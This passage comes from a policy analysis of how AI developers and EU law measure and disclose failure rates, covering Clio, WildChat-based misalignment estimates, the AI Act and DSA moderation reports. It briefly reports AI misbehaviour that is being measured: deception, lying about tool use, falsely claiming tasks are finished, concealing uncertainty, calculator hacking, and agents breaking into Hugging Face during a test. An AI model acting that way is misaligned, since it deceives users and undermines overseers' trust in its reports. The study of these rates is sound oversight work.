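Asking for consent would make this reading more acceptable, but it would also change the sample. Anthropic relies on its privacy policy for aggregate analysis by machine. Tamkin and colleagues also checked Clio's work by hand on 200 conversations, half of them random and half flagged by safety tools. In the disempowerment study, by contrast, the person who checked Opus read only conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback. These differ from ordinary traffic, since Haiku discarded 78% of the feedback conversations in the study's screening test but 93% of the main sample. A grader's false-alarm rate on one group may therefore not hold for the other. A developer could at least run its AI grader on both groups and publish the difference without any further human reading.

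Like OpenAI's forecasts, the published results in the Clio paper and the pilot leave out business customers, including those that reach Claude through the API. Some have agreements under which Anthropic doesn't retain their data, so it has nothing to grade later. Measuring error rates for the others may be possible, since Anthropic already runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations and restricts the results to authorised staff. A bank or hospital could also run a published grading prompt on its own logs and report only the number of failures and the total. It wouldn't have to share its customers' conversations, but the developer would have to trust its count.

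Very rare failures are difficult for a different reason: noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 makes it hard to tell whether a sample contains one failure, none or three. Clio drops small groups, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Yet one conversation that preceded a death may matter more than a thousand flattering replies. Investigators would need its details to learn from it, and those details could easily identify the person.

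Finally, measurement requires a kind of surveillance. To estimate that about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, Opus had to judge whether individual users were in crisis. Differential privacy protects the published number, but not the thousands of such labels on the developer's computers. Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules. For that purpose, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic has used Clio this way to ban networks of automated accounts that produced spam.

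Tamkin and colleagues recognise that a tool like this could threaten civil liberties, and they describe limits on who can use it and how long data is kept. A disclosure rule could go further by requiring developers to delete the label on each conversation after counting it. Developers would then not need to keep a list of their most vulnerable users, though they would have to draw a new sample to recheck an old rate.

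## Estimating failure rates from public chat data

Outsiders can't read a developer's logs, but with a realistic sample of what people ask, they could put those questions to its models, grade the answers, and compare the estimated error rate with the one the developer published. In June 2026, OpenAI tested how close such an estimate comes to the real rate.

### What WildChat contains

OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 through two chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they hosted on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anyone could use the chatbots for free and without an account, after agreeing twice that the researchers could collect and publish the conversations. The team then removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details.

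Because the users consented, a researcher can read WildChat and check a grader's verdicts by hand, which the outside groups in Anthropic's pilot could not do with Claude's traffic. But people who know that strangers may read their messages probably leave out their most private problems. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid elsewhere. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user messages, mostly for sexual content. It flagged about 0.05% for self-harm, so 100,000 turns would include around 50 on that subject, too few to estimate precisely how often a model handles them badly.

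The original replies in WildChat come from models OpenAI has long since replaced. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examines 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures that users did not point out, but its results describe GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers have to generate new replies to learn about a current model.

### How close the estimates came

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) applied OpenAI's deployment simulation to about 100,000 random WildChat conversations. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply: o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the replies in 19 categories, 11 on forbidden content and eight on deception and similar behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with failure rates in private ChatGPT traffic, which they estimated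 from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

Both also co-wrote the paper by Williams and colleagues, which includes a similar test on three of the models. The blog post and the paper give different figures. In the table, an error of 3 means the estimate was three times the real rate or a third of it.

| | Blog post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, from o3 to GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 |
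| Average error using WildChat | Roughly 3, for the paper's three models | 2.44 |
| Average error using recent private traffic | Not given as an average | 1.75 |
| Average error for deception and similar behaviour | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| The same, with the model's reasoning hidden from the grader | 4.0 | 3.1 |

If the estimate from WildChat is 30 per 100,000 turns, an error of a factor of 3 in either direction means the real rate is 10 or 90. Some errors were much larger. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11, which would widen the range to about 3 to 330.

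WildChat was most useful for telling common failures from rare ones. In the blog post, the correlation between estimated and real rates was 0.65, with rates spanning four orders of magnitude. In the paper, the correlation was 0.91 for forecasts from recent private traffic, though the set of models and categories was somewhat different.

Comparing models is harder, because their rates are often close together. In 16 of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, the real rate changed by less than a factor of three between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Estimates could still put two models in the right order if they were wrong by the same factor for both. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models within each category, once by WildChat rate and once by real rate. The mean rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The estimates identified the better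 of two models 63.9% of the time. That is significantly better than guessing, but a regulator who relied on the estimates would choose the wrong model more than a third of the time.

Some of the agreement may come from the grader, since the same AI model judged the public and private replies. Suppose the true rates are 2 and 10 per 100,000, a fivefold difference. If the grader wrongly flags 20 acceptable replies per 100,000 in both sets, the measured rates are about 22 and 30, which look fairly similar. Sheahan and Carroll argue that fixed quirks of the grader can't explain all of the agreement, because the estimates also reflect differences between models. For example, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use, even though the WildChat conversations predate that behaviour. This is a good argument that the method detects something real, but it doesn't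 show how much of the agreement would remain with a perfect grader.

### Agentic work and hidden reasoning

WildChat is much less informative about agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had only one or two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll linked six categories to agentic work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others.

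The average error of 37 can't be typical of the six agentic categories, because they make up most of the eight categories for deception and similar behaviour, where the average error was only 3.6. A few very large errors could explain both figures if Sheahan and Carroll calculated the two averages differently, but they don't say how they calculated the 37. It is safer to conclude that the agentic estimates are sometimes very inaccurate. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where agentic conversations are far less common than in Codex, so the test can't show how well WildChat would predict a coding agent's failures.

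Outside testers also usually can't see a model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's grader uses it to judge, for instance, whether a model presented something as fact after reasoning that it was false. Hiding the reasoning made the estimates only somewhat worse on average, and in the paper the difference was not statistically significant. But in the blog post, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A confident answer can look the same whether or not the model had doubts, so a grader that sees only the answer has little evidence of them.

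Unlike outsiders, OpenAI could also generate the replies with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses. Outsiders would normally use the API, and results obtained this way may not hold for the chatbot, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). The paper's researchers tested chatbots directly, but limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that pace, 100,000 conversations would take 83 days.

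### Fifteen models on the same prompts

Giving every model the same prompts removes one of the main obstacles to comparing companies, which is that their users make different requests. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories, including OpenAI. They then asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained any behaviour it considered misaligned, and ranked the models by how often it found a problem. They did not use OpenAI's categories because each company draws its own line between acceptable and forbidden content.

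An OpenAI model was therefore grading OpenAI's competitors. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the grader may have been "marking its own homework" and favoured models trained under similar policies. When they repeated the grading with o3, only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it could share the bias.

A comparison with Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations, is more reassuring. Eleven models had scores from both methods, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. If GPT-5.4 had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, they should have ranked higher on WildChat than on Petri. A milder bias could still have improved their scores without changing the order. Newer models also tended to do better on both tests, which would produce considerable agreement on its own. Having a Claude or Gemini model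 grade the same replies would be a simple further check.

Even with an unbiased grader, the ranking would not show how often each product fails its own users. Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may favor OpenAI's models because it consists of old conversations with them. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 62% of the opening prompts asked for help with writing and 7% concerned coding, whereas software development made up around 40% of Claude.ai use in Anthropic's disempowerment study.

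Outsiders could correct for part of this mismatch if developers published what people use their products for. They would measure the failure rate for each topic on WildChat and weight it by that topic's share of real use:

estimated rate = Σ (share of real use on topic *k* × failure rate on topic *k*)

Suppose a model fails in 0.2% of coding replies and 0.05% of all others. Its overall failure rate would be about 0.06% if 7% of replies involved coding, as in WildChat, and 0.11% if 40% did. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, already gives some figures on how people use ChatGPT in and outside work. Reweighting WildChat's failure rates can correct for a different mix of uses, but not for uses that WildChat lacks altogether, such as long sessions with modern tools.

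### Whether outsiders still need the developer's figures

These results weaken the claim that only developers can estimate failure rates. For ordinary chat, an outsider can tell roughly whether a failure happens once in 1,000 turns or once in 100,000. If a developer published a rate of 5 per 100,000 turns and the estimate from WildChat was 500, the developer would need to explain the difference. But outsiders probably wouldn't notice if a developer reported half its real rate.

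Without OpenAI's comparison against private data, outsiders also couldn't have told whether the method's typical error was a factor of 3 or 300. That error may change as people use AI differently, and the test didn't include any other developer's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check public datasets against their own traffic, which would require at least some disclosure. If a company published the ratio between its real rate and its WildChat rate for each category, anyone could measure the WildChat rate and multiply it by the ratio to get the real rate.

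A model's published failure rates can also help outsiders estimate the next model's. Assuming that GPT-5.4's rates would match GPT-5.2's would have produced estimates that were wrong by an average factor of about 2.0 across the paper's 20 categories. That error is smaller than WildChat's 2.44, although WildChat's figure is an average over three models. The same approach would have failed badly for extremist content in GPT-5.1, which was about 18 times as common as in GPT-5. Public testing would therefore be most useful alongside published rates, to look for large changes between disclosures.

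### Newer data and researcher access

A larger version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in the dataset's later traffic, much of which did not look like conversation. The study therefore used only data from before September 2024, four months after the original collection ended.

Public data on coding agents has improved much more. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to log their work publicly. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns. Some of those corrections may reflect taste, so this figure is not an error rate. The collection may also miss sessions that developers abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each deserved a score of zero, the average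 success rating would drop from 73 to 59 out of 100.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by collecting 635,886 sessions that GitHub, a platform for sharing code, displays publicly. The sessions come from 40,565 popular projects and include failed attempts. Researchers can count failures in this real work without replaying anything, and they can calculate a failure rate because they know the total number of sessions. This is a clear exception to the claim that only developers hold the evidence, but nearly all the sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot agent, and none come from private projects.

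Users can also donate their own chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used histories that 300 people obtained through their right of access under EU privacy law and gave to researchers. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people had shared for payment. Donated histories contain the replies people received, but they are hard to collect in large numbers. If each of 300 donors supplied 200 turns, a failure that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns would appear about three times.

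For larger samples, researchers still depend on the companies. Anthropic is inviting others to express interest in its research programme, though it found the pilot slow and resource-intensive. The three groups in that pilot studied collaboration, users' feelings and productivity, not error rates. Through OpenAI's economic research exchange, researchers can propose projects that use approved data from ChatGPT, the API or Codex. In both schemes, the company whose product is being studied decides who gets access.

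EU law may soon give researchers another source of data. In August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine, with additional duties that apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vetted researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks, including risks to minors and mental health, and to assess OpenAI's safeguards, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate Google's AI Overviews. But the Commission based its decision on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unsettled how far the law covers ordinary chat. Under a narrow reading, researchers might get data on how ChatGPT selects news sources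 but not on how it replies to someone in crisis.

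## The EU AI Act's monitoring rules

Researchers who gain access to a company's data may find that the company never measured its AI system's error rate. The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI in force since August 2024, will make that less likely for some systems by requiring the companies that sell them to monitor performance for as long as the systems are in use. It will not require the companies to publish the results.

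The duty covers high-risk systems. Some are for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates (Annex I), such as medical devices. Under the Act, the company that develops and sells a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool, is a deployer.

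### What Article 72 requires

The monitoring duty is in Article 72, whose four paragraphs appear, as amended in July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 72* page. Under paragraph 1, the provider must set up and document a monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks.

The main obligation is in paragraph 2, which requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, so it can't just wait for complaints. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and it must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. Where relevant, the provider must also study how its system interacts with other AI systems. Police forces don't have to hand over sensitive operational data, so a company that sells to them may know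 less about its system's errors than one that sells to employers.

The article doesn't specify a metric, a sample size or how often to measure. Without something like a live-traffic error rate, a provider would struggle to show that its system was still accurate, but the provider can decide what counts as an error.

Paragraph 3 of Article 72 requires a written monitoring plan, which the provider keeps in its technical documentation, the file it prepares for regulators. The paragraph does not list what the plan must contain. The *Article 72* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording together. The old wording required the Commission to adopt a binding template and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026. Five months after that deadline, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the requirement with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September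 2027.

Legislators wanted to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations. That is sensible up to a point, since a hiring tool and a heart monitor fail in different ways. But a binding list could have required every provider to state how it defines an error, what denominator it uses for its error rate and how accurate its grader is. Without such a list, a regulator with monitoring results from two hiring tools may be unable to compare them.

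If a product already has a monitoring plan under another EU law, paragraph 4 lets its provider add the AI requirements to that plan, as long as the protection is equivalent. Some financial institutions have the same option.

None of the four paragraphs mentions publication. The Act defines post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. Its purpose is to get faults fixed, which a provider can do without telling the public.

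### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Legislators postponed them in 2026 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

The amendment postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set their accuracy requirements, but it did not change the starting date of Article 72 or Article 73, which covers incident reports. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reporting. In practice, neither article will have any effect until the new dates, because both cover only high-risk systems and the rules that classify those systems don't apply yet.

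Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a vendor sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without monitoring it under Article 72. Most software changes often, so many vendors will probably lose this exemption, but they may dispute whether a routine update is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

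### Where an accuracy figure can go

The first accuracy figure comes from tests before release. Article 15 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use that deployers receive with the system. Under Article 13, these instructions must also explain what level of accuracy to expect, what could affect it and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people.

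Providers can choose a flattering metric, because Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. For example, if one applicant in ten is qualified, a hiring tool that rejects everybody is 90% accurate.

The public will be able to see the declared figure too. Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database that anyone can search, and Annex VIII requires providers to include the instructions for use. Instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control stay out of the database. The 2026 amendment shortened the entries only for Annex III systems that their providers consider not to be high-risk. The database has no field for an error rate measured after release.

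The error rate goes into the provider's records. Regulators can demand it, and the technical documentation must contain enough information for them to judge whether the system complies. Equality bodies and other authorities that enforce fundamental rights can also request the documents they need through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale.

A failure in use can also reach regulators through a serious-incident report. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

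- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A widespread infringement is an unlawful practice that harms people's collective interests in several countries. The authority must act within seven days and immediately notify the Commission. If the incident breaches fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the bodies that enforce those rights. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to inform the public.

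The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, but a drop triggers a report only if it causes one of the listed harms. The draft counts a breach of fundamental rights only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. The Commission wanted to avoid flooding authorities with reports that need no action. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warned that the threshold for a serious incident would be hard to apply uniformly, and regulators and companies could easily disagree about what counts as "large scale".

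Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information that they obtain. Providers can still publish their own figures. Some figures could also appear in enforcement decisions, because the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must publish its decisions against companies it supervises. When it does, it must take account of their interest in confidentiality.

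### A hiring tool whose error rate doubles

Suppose a vendor launches a CV-screening tool in 2028. In tests, the tool wrongly rejected 4% of qualified applicants. A year later the rate is 8%, because employers have started using it for jobs that attract many people with foreign qualifications.

The vendor may not notice, since employers rarely look again at people the tool has rejected. To measure the rate, the vendor needs employers to let people review a random sample of all applications. If one applicant in ten is qualified, a sample of 5,000 CVs will contain about 500 qualified people. If the tool rejected 40 of them, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 5.8% to 10.7%, entirely above 4%. With only 1,000 CVs and eight wrongful rejections among 100 qualified people, the interval would run from 3.5% to 15%, and the vendor could not be sure the rate had changed. Article 72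 doesn't set a minimum sample size.

Once the vendor knows about the increase, it must decide whether the tool still meets the Act's accuracy requirements. If it doesn't, Article 20 requires the vendor to fix, withdraw, disable or recall the tool and to inform employers. If the vendor keeps selling the tool, it may also need to revise the instructions, because Article 13 requires them to be correct. The revised instructions would go into the public database, so the 8% could become public. But the vendor might argue that its original test result was still accurate, and add only a warning about foreign qualifications.

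The vendor's duty to file an incident report depends on whom the tool rejects. If the extra errors affect all groups about equally, the vendor probably doesn't have to file one. But if men and women apply in equal numbers, the overall error rate would also be 8% if the rate were still 4% for men but had risen to 12% for women. One example of a reportable breach in the Commission's draft guidance is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender. The vendor would then have 15 days to report it, or two if it counted as a widespread infringement.

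The vendor would find this out only if it calculated separate rates for men and women. To calculate rates by ethnicity, it would need more sensitive data. The Act lets providers process such data to detect bias, but only when other data isn't sufficient, and they must delete it afterwards.

The people affected by the tool would learn the two rates in these ways:

| | 4% in tests | 8% in use |
|---|---|---|
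| Employer using the tool | From the instructions | If the vendor reports a fault or revises the instructions |
| Market surveillance authority | From the instructions or documentation | On request, or possibly through an incident report |
| Equality body | From the public database | Through the market surveillance authority |
| Employer choosing a tool | From the public database | Only if the vendor publishes it |
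| Rejected applicant | From the public database | Only if the vendor publishes it |

A rejected applicant may also have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. The employer doesn't have to include an error rate, and may not know it.

### Why most chatbots fall outside Article 72

The Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are not on the Annex III list, although people use them for advice about health, money and work. Article 72 therefore doesn't require OpenAI to monitor ChatGPT's factual errors or its replies to suicidal users.

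If another business turns a chatbot into a hiring tool, that business becomes the provider and has to do the monitoring. Under the 2026 amendment, the original developer must tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it the technical access it needs. Business customers could therefore learn some error rates privately. But a developer avoids these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

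The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. All developers must publish a summary of their training data. They must also prepare documentation for the AI Office and for businesses that build on their models, except for free, open-source models that are not among the most powerful. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

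Developers can use the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted, to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories promise to monitor their most powerful models after release, and the Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, offering rewards for finding flaws and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to these models.

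Developers of models with systemic risks send the AI Office a model report describing those risks and the model's safeguards, normally by the time of release. They must update it if they learn something that undermines their case for the model's safety, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories also promise to define who is responsible for monitoring risks and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This partly answers the objection that measurement is too expensive, since the companies have already agreed to pay for some of it.

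But the Code covers systemic risks, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. It lists a tendency to hallucinate among the model traits that could contribute to such risks, but a developer could comply without calculating how often its chatbot gives ordinary users false information.

The public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their model reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summaries must describe the risk assessment results in general terms but need not include any rate measured on live traffic.

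Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code's deadlines range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for most other serious harms, with five days for a major cybersecurity breach. Commentators disagree about which incidents the duty covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argued that this incident was reportable but that future ones might not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questioned whether the Act had required a report that OpenAI filed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

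### Should only regulators see the results?

The main argument for confidential reporting is that it encourages candour. A company that expects lawyers to quote its figures, as they did in the Raine case, has a reason to look less hard for failures. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them, but a provider worried about being quoted could still define errors leniently. Confidentiality reduces that temptation but does not remove it, because the regulator can also impose penalties.

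Regulators are also better placed than the public to interpret an error rate. They can ask why it doubled, whether the mix of cases changed and how many true failures the grader misses. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand access, appoint independent auditors and fine companies for misleading answers. These powers make it much harder for a company to manipulate the error rate it reports.

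Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold a breakdown of errors by industry than to withhold a single overall rate. The underlying records should also stay confidential, because they contain applicants' personal data.

The case for publication is that employers and job applicants need the error rates too, not only regulators. Without publication, an employer comparing two hiring tools will see only the test results their vendors declared, even if one tool has since become twice as likely to reject qualified people. An applicant who knew that the tool wrongly rejects about one qualified person in 12 would have a better reason to ask for a human review. Regulators could act on behalf of employers and applicants, but only if they have the staff to read what they receive. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because countries had been slow to set up these authorities, so relying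 on them alone would be risky. Stein and colleagues' warning about regulators that promise companies full confidentiality applies here too.

Candour matters most in incident reports, where staff have to explain what went wrong and who knew about it. The need for candour is a weaker reason to withhold an overall error rate that every provider must calculate. The EU could keep incident reports and raw data confidential but require providers to add their latest error rate from real use to the public database, next to the accuracy they declared at launch. Regulators would need to set common definitions and re-grade samples, and vendors whose customers receive unusually difficult applications would need space to explain their results. The EU already requires online platforms to publish error rates for automated content moderation.

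## Error rates that online platforms must publish in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers search engines and services that carry or host other people's content. Under Article 15, a company that moderates content automatically must publish indicators of its systems' accuracy and possible error rate. Most services report once a year. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report twice a year, and Article 42 requires them to break the figures down by official EU language.

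A moderation system can err by removing a post that broke no rule or by leaving up one that did. Both errors happen in live use, so these reports are good evidence of what companies publish when the law requires them to disclose error rates. Until mid-2025, each platform chose how to measure those rates.

### Facebook's overturn rate

The indicator in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) is the "automation overturn rate", the share of automatic removals that the company later reversed. For the first half of 2025, it was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta counted reversals up to the end of July, so a mistake made in late June had only one month to be corrected, compared with seven months for one made in January.

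For ordinary posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. It was 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian. These gaps may reflect worse moderation in some languages, or users who appeal more often. Meta did not publish the number of removals in each language, so the Maltese figure could also be noise.

All 24 language rates are higher than the combined 4.1%, so 4.1% can't be their average. The combined rate must cover other things too, probably including accounts. Facebook automatically closed 105 million accounts and removed 19 million posts in those six months. The number of accounts it restored after appeals was less than 1% of the number it closed, so counting accounts would lower the combined rate considerably. Users would learn little from the 4.1% about how often Facebook wrongly deletes posts.

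### Errors that nobody contests

Meta cautions that some restored posts had not been removed in error, and that some posts removed in error are not restored. Its figures on appeals show how many wrongly removed posts could remain unrestored. The table covers Facebook posts removed by either a person or a machine. The percentages are approximate because some appeals concern posts removed before the period began.

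| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Restored after appeal, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook's removals for cybersecurity and hateful conduct were equally accurate when measured by restored posts. But few people appealed cybersecurity removals, and almost all of those appeals succeeded. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the error rate for cybersecurity would be 94%. The true rate is surely much lower, because people who post malicious links have little reason to appeal, but nobody can tell from appeals whether it is 3% or 30%.

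Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Meta therefore probably made more mistakes, though it is impossible to tell from the appeals how many.

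A platform can also lower its overturn rate by making appeals harder. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). If that is right, Meta's overturn rate omits some errors because users could not contest them properly.

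Harmful posts that stay up don't affect the overturn rate. In the same six months, people who had reported posts asked Facebook 1.9 million times to reconsider leaving them up, and Facebook then removed about 190,000, having missed those violations the first time. These numbers still exclude violations that nobody reported or that users gave up on after one refusal.

### What the standard template changed

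The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required platforms to use a reporting template since July 2025. Platforms must report the precision, recall and accuracy of each automated moderation system separately, and describe how they calculated them. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave content up. Platforms must also explain substantive changes in how they calculate their moderation figures, and keep every version of a report public for at least five years. OpenAI had no such obligations when it changed its factual-error tests.

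The template does not prescribe how to draw a sample or who decides whether a removal was right. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports to use it, which eight large social media platforms published for the second half of 2025. Converted into error rates, the overall results for six of them are:

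| Platform | All decisions that were wrong | Removals that were wrong | Violations missed | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0% | 4% | 48% | 24 languages |
| Pinterest | 8% | 4% | 7% | None |
| Snapchat | 16% | 6% | 5% | By country |
| TikTok | 8.2% | 2.4% | 6.2% | By country |
| X | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 7 languages |
| YouTube (user content) | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.85% | By country |

The accuracy figures in the first column are nearly useless for ranking the platforms, because most posts break no rules and leaving them up counts as a correct decision. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed almost half of the violations. YouTube's accuracy was 98.9%, although its systems apparently missed nearly all violations.

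If all three rates describe the same items, they can also be used to calculate what share of the items each platform measured were violations. For every 100 violations, TikTok missed 6.2 and removed 93.8. At its stated precision, it also removed about 2.3 innocent items, which makes 8.5 errors per 100 violations. TikTok made 8.2 errors per 100 items of any kind, so about 96% of the items must have been violations.

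The same calculation gives 75% for X, 74% for Pinterest and 1.1% for YouTube. TikTok seems to have tested its systems on content that nearly all broke the rules, while YouTube used content much closer to ordinary uploads. The calculation gives 145% for Snapchat, which is impossible, so Snapchat's three rates can't describe the same set of items. Ranking these platforms by any column would mean comparing tests on very different material.

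TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today, and its template gives the same figure for recall. But TikTok can only count violations it knows about, so its recall is probably the share of known violations that automated systems handled without human review. A harmful video that nobody caught would not lower that figure.

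TikTok defines a correct removal more clearly. Global Dating Insights reported that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions, which matches the precision in the template. Six months earlier, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an "accuracy rate of 99.2%" without defining it. A reader who compared this with the new accuracy of 91.8% would conclude that errors had risen tenfold, from 0.8% to 8.2%. But TikTok may have been calling precision accuracy before, in which case errors tripled to 2.4%, or it may have changed its method.

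Meta's new precision figure for Facebook, 96%, is almost exactly 100% minus the earlier overturn rate of 4.1%. Meta may therefore still be counting reversed decisions under a new name, though the match could be a coincidence.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content is hard to believe as a measure of its whole moderation system. The company reported about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in the same period, and said it automated a large share of them. For advertisements, it reported a recall of 99.96%. YouTube probably defined recall for user content in some unusual way, but a reader who sees only the number could conclude that its moderation barely works.

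The template improved reporting in one way, since platforms now publish a figure for missed violations, which overturn rates left out. A similar rule for chatbots would need to go further by specifying which conversations developers sample, as well as naming the measures.

### What researchers and auditors found

Only Facebook and Instagram broke down their error rates by all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it reported by country instead. That is reasonable for a service built on photos, but a country breakdown can't show whether a system works worse in Hungarian than in German when people in Hungary and Germany post in several languages.

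Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public database to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision. The two should agree, but often they did not:

| Platform | Own-initiative actions in the report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
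| YouTube (user content) | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |

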